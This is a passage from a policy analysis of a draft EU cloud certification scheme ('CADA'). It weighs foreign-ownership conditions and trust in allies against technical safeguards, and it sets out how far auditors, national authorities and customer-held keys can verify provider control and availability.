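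CADA already contains something close to a test for adversaries. Even at Level 1, a foreign-owned provider must guarantee that its owner's country has no law requiring it to report software flaws to the authorities before they are known to have been exploited. China has had such a law since 2021. It requires reports within two days, which could help Chinese intelligence services break into systems. The condition would probably exclude Chinese-owned providers from the whole scheme, but not American ones.

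But allies have used their leverage too. In 2026 the United States cut off foreign users from two AI models and imposed sanctions on a court in the Netherlands, a NATO member. ICLE answers that pressure from an ally tends to be open, reversible and possible to contest. The model suspension partly supports this because Washington lifted the controls, but European customers had no part in the talks that led to that decision. A reversible cut-off can also harm a hospital that needs its list in the morning as much as a permanent one would.

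The suspension also exposes a weakness in ITIF's criteria, which measure how a government behaves when it wants data and are a poorer guide to whether it will interrupt a service for its own reasons. The United States would have scored well in 2024, because it has independent courts and has signed the agreements on cybercrime and government access to data that ITIF would count in its favour, yet it issued the order two years later.

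A political list of allies would also be hard to keep current. The Commission would have to remove a country when relations worsened, but removal would then look like an insult and might provoke retaliation, so the Commission would be tempted to wait. An agency with a five-year contract could end up depending on a government that had changed completely since the agency signed. Legal conditions like those in the present draft are less flexible, but the Commission can apply them without declaring that a country is no longer an ally.

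The distinction seems most useful for confidentiality. If the agency holds its own encryption keys, an allied government has few ways left to read the agency's data, and courts and treaties restrain that government further. For availability, trust in an ally is a weaker safeguard than a tested substitute, because neither keys nor treaties keep a service running once its provider is ordered to stop.

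### What audits can establish

Ownership rules and technical safeguards both depend on auditors, whether to find out who controls the provider or to check that the safeguards work.

Auditors are good at checking things that leave records. They can visit the data centre, compare employment contracts with the list of administrators, test whether someone can log in from outside the EU, and confirm that a departed employee's account is closed. They can also watch the provider switch to its substitute software. If the agency's contract requires customer-held keys, they can check where the keys are created and whether the provider's systems ever receive them.

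Auditors have more trouble proving that foreign control does not exist. The European Commission's draft lists the evidence of foreign control that they should request, including shareholder registers, loans, long-term supply contracts and the rules for appointing directors. To show that there are no other sources of foreign control, the provider can submit a declaration from its own management board. That declaration may be false, either because the board does not know about a secret agreement between shareholders or because it is dishonest.

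The draft also requires details only of owners with at least 5% of the shares or votes, or with certain special rights. Six investors with 4.9% each would together hold 29.4%, which can be enough to dominate shareholder meetings if the other shares are widely dispersed. The provider must report any agreement between such investors, but an auditor who doesn't know about the agreement will see six small shareholders with no apparent connection.

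Another limit is that an auditor reviews each service only once a year. If a provider's ownership changes on a random day and nobody reports it, the next review will come six months later on average. Providers must report important changes as soon as possible and face penalties for breaking the rules, so the gap will be shorter for honest companies. Even a day can matter for technical settings, because a provider could show an auditor a correctly configured server on Monday and change it on Tuesday.

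The provider chooses and pays its auditor, as Microsoft did with the firm that assessed its escort system. The draft tries to limit favouritism by banning fees that depend on the result and excluding auditors that sold the provider other services connected with the audit in the previous year. Auditors must also have proven expertise, but they don't need accreditation from a public body. Eurosmart would require accreditation and make recognition expire after three years. Both changes would help, although an accredited auditor would still work mainly from what the provider discloses.

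National authorities provide a second check. The authority in the provider's home country has 60 days to examine the evidence, and authorities elsewhere then have 60 days to object. Once recognised, a service is approved throughout the EU, and only the home country can enforce the rules against it. A company with something to hide would therefore have a reason to base itself in the country with the smallest or most accommodating authority. At Level 1, small and medium-sized providers would not face this check, because every member state would automatically accept their own statements.

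Some of the evidence that CADA requires may be impossible to produce. A provider that runs the agency's machines can always switch them off, so no auditor can truthfully certify that the provider cannot disrupt the service. An auditor can confirm narrower claims, such as that the foreign parent has no accounts on the system and no right to give orders to the staff in Europe. ICLE proposes similarly precise requirements for data. For stored files, the provider should show that only the customer has the keys or that the provider keeps no data. For data in use, the provider should have to show only that it uses the best available protection, since nobody can honestly promise more.

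The agency can fill some of these gaps with its own checks and contract terms. It can run attestation every night instead of once a year, and it controls the keys that depend on the result. The contract can require the provider to give notice before any change of owner and let the agency leave without a penalty if it objects. The agency could then stop sending keys on the day it learned of a sale, without waiting for an auditor to decide whether the provider still qualified for its level.
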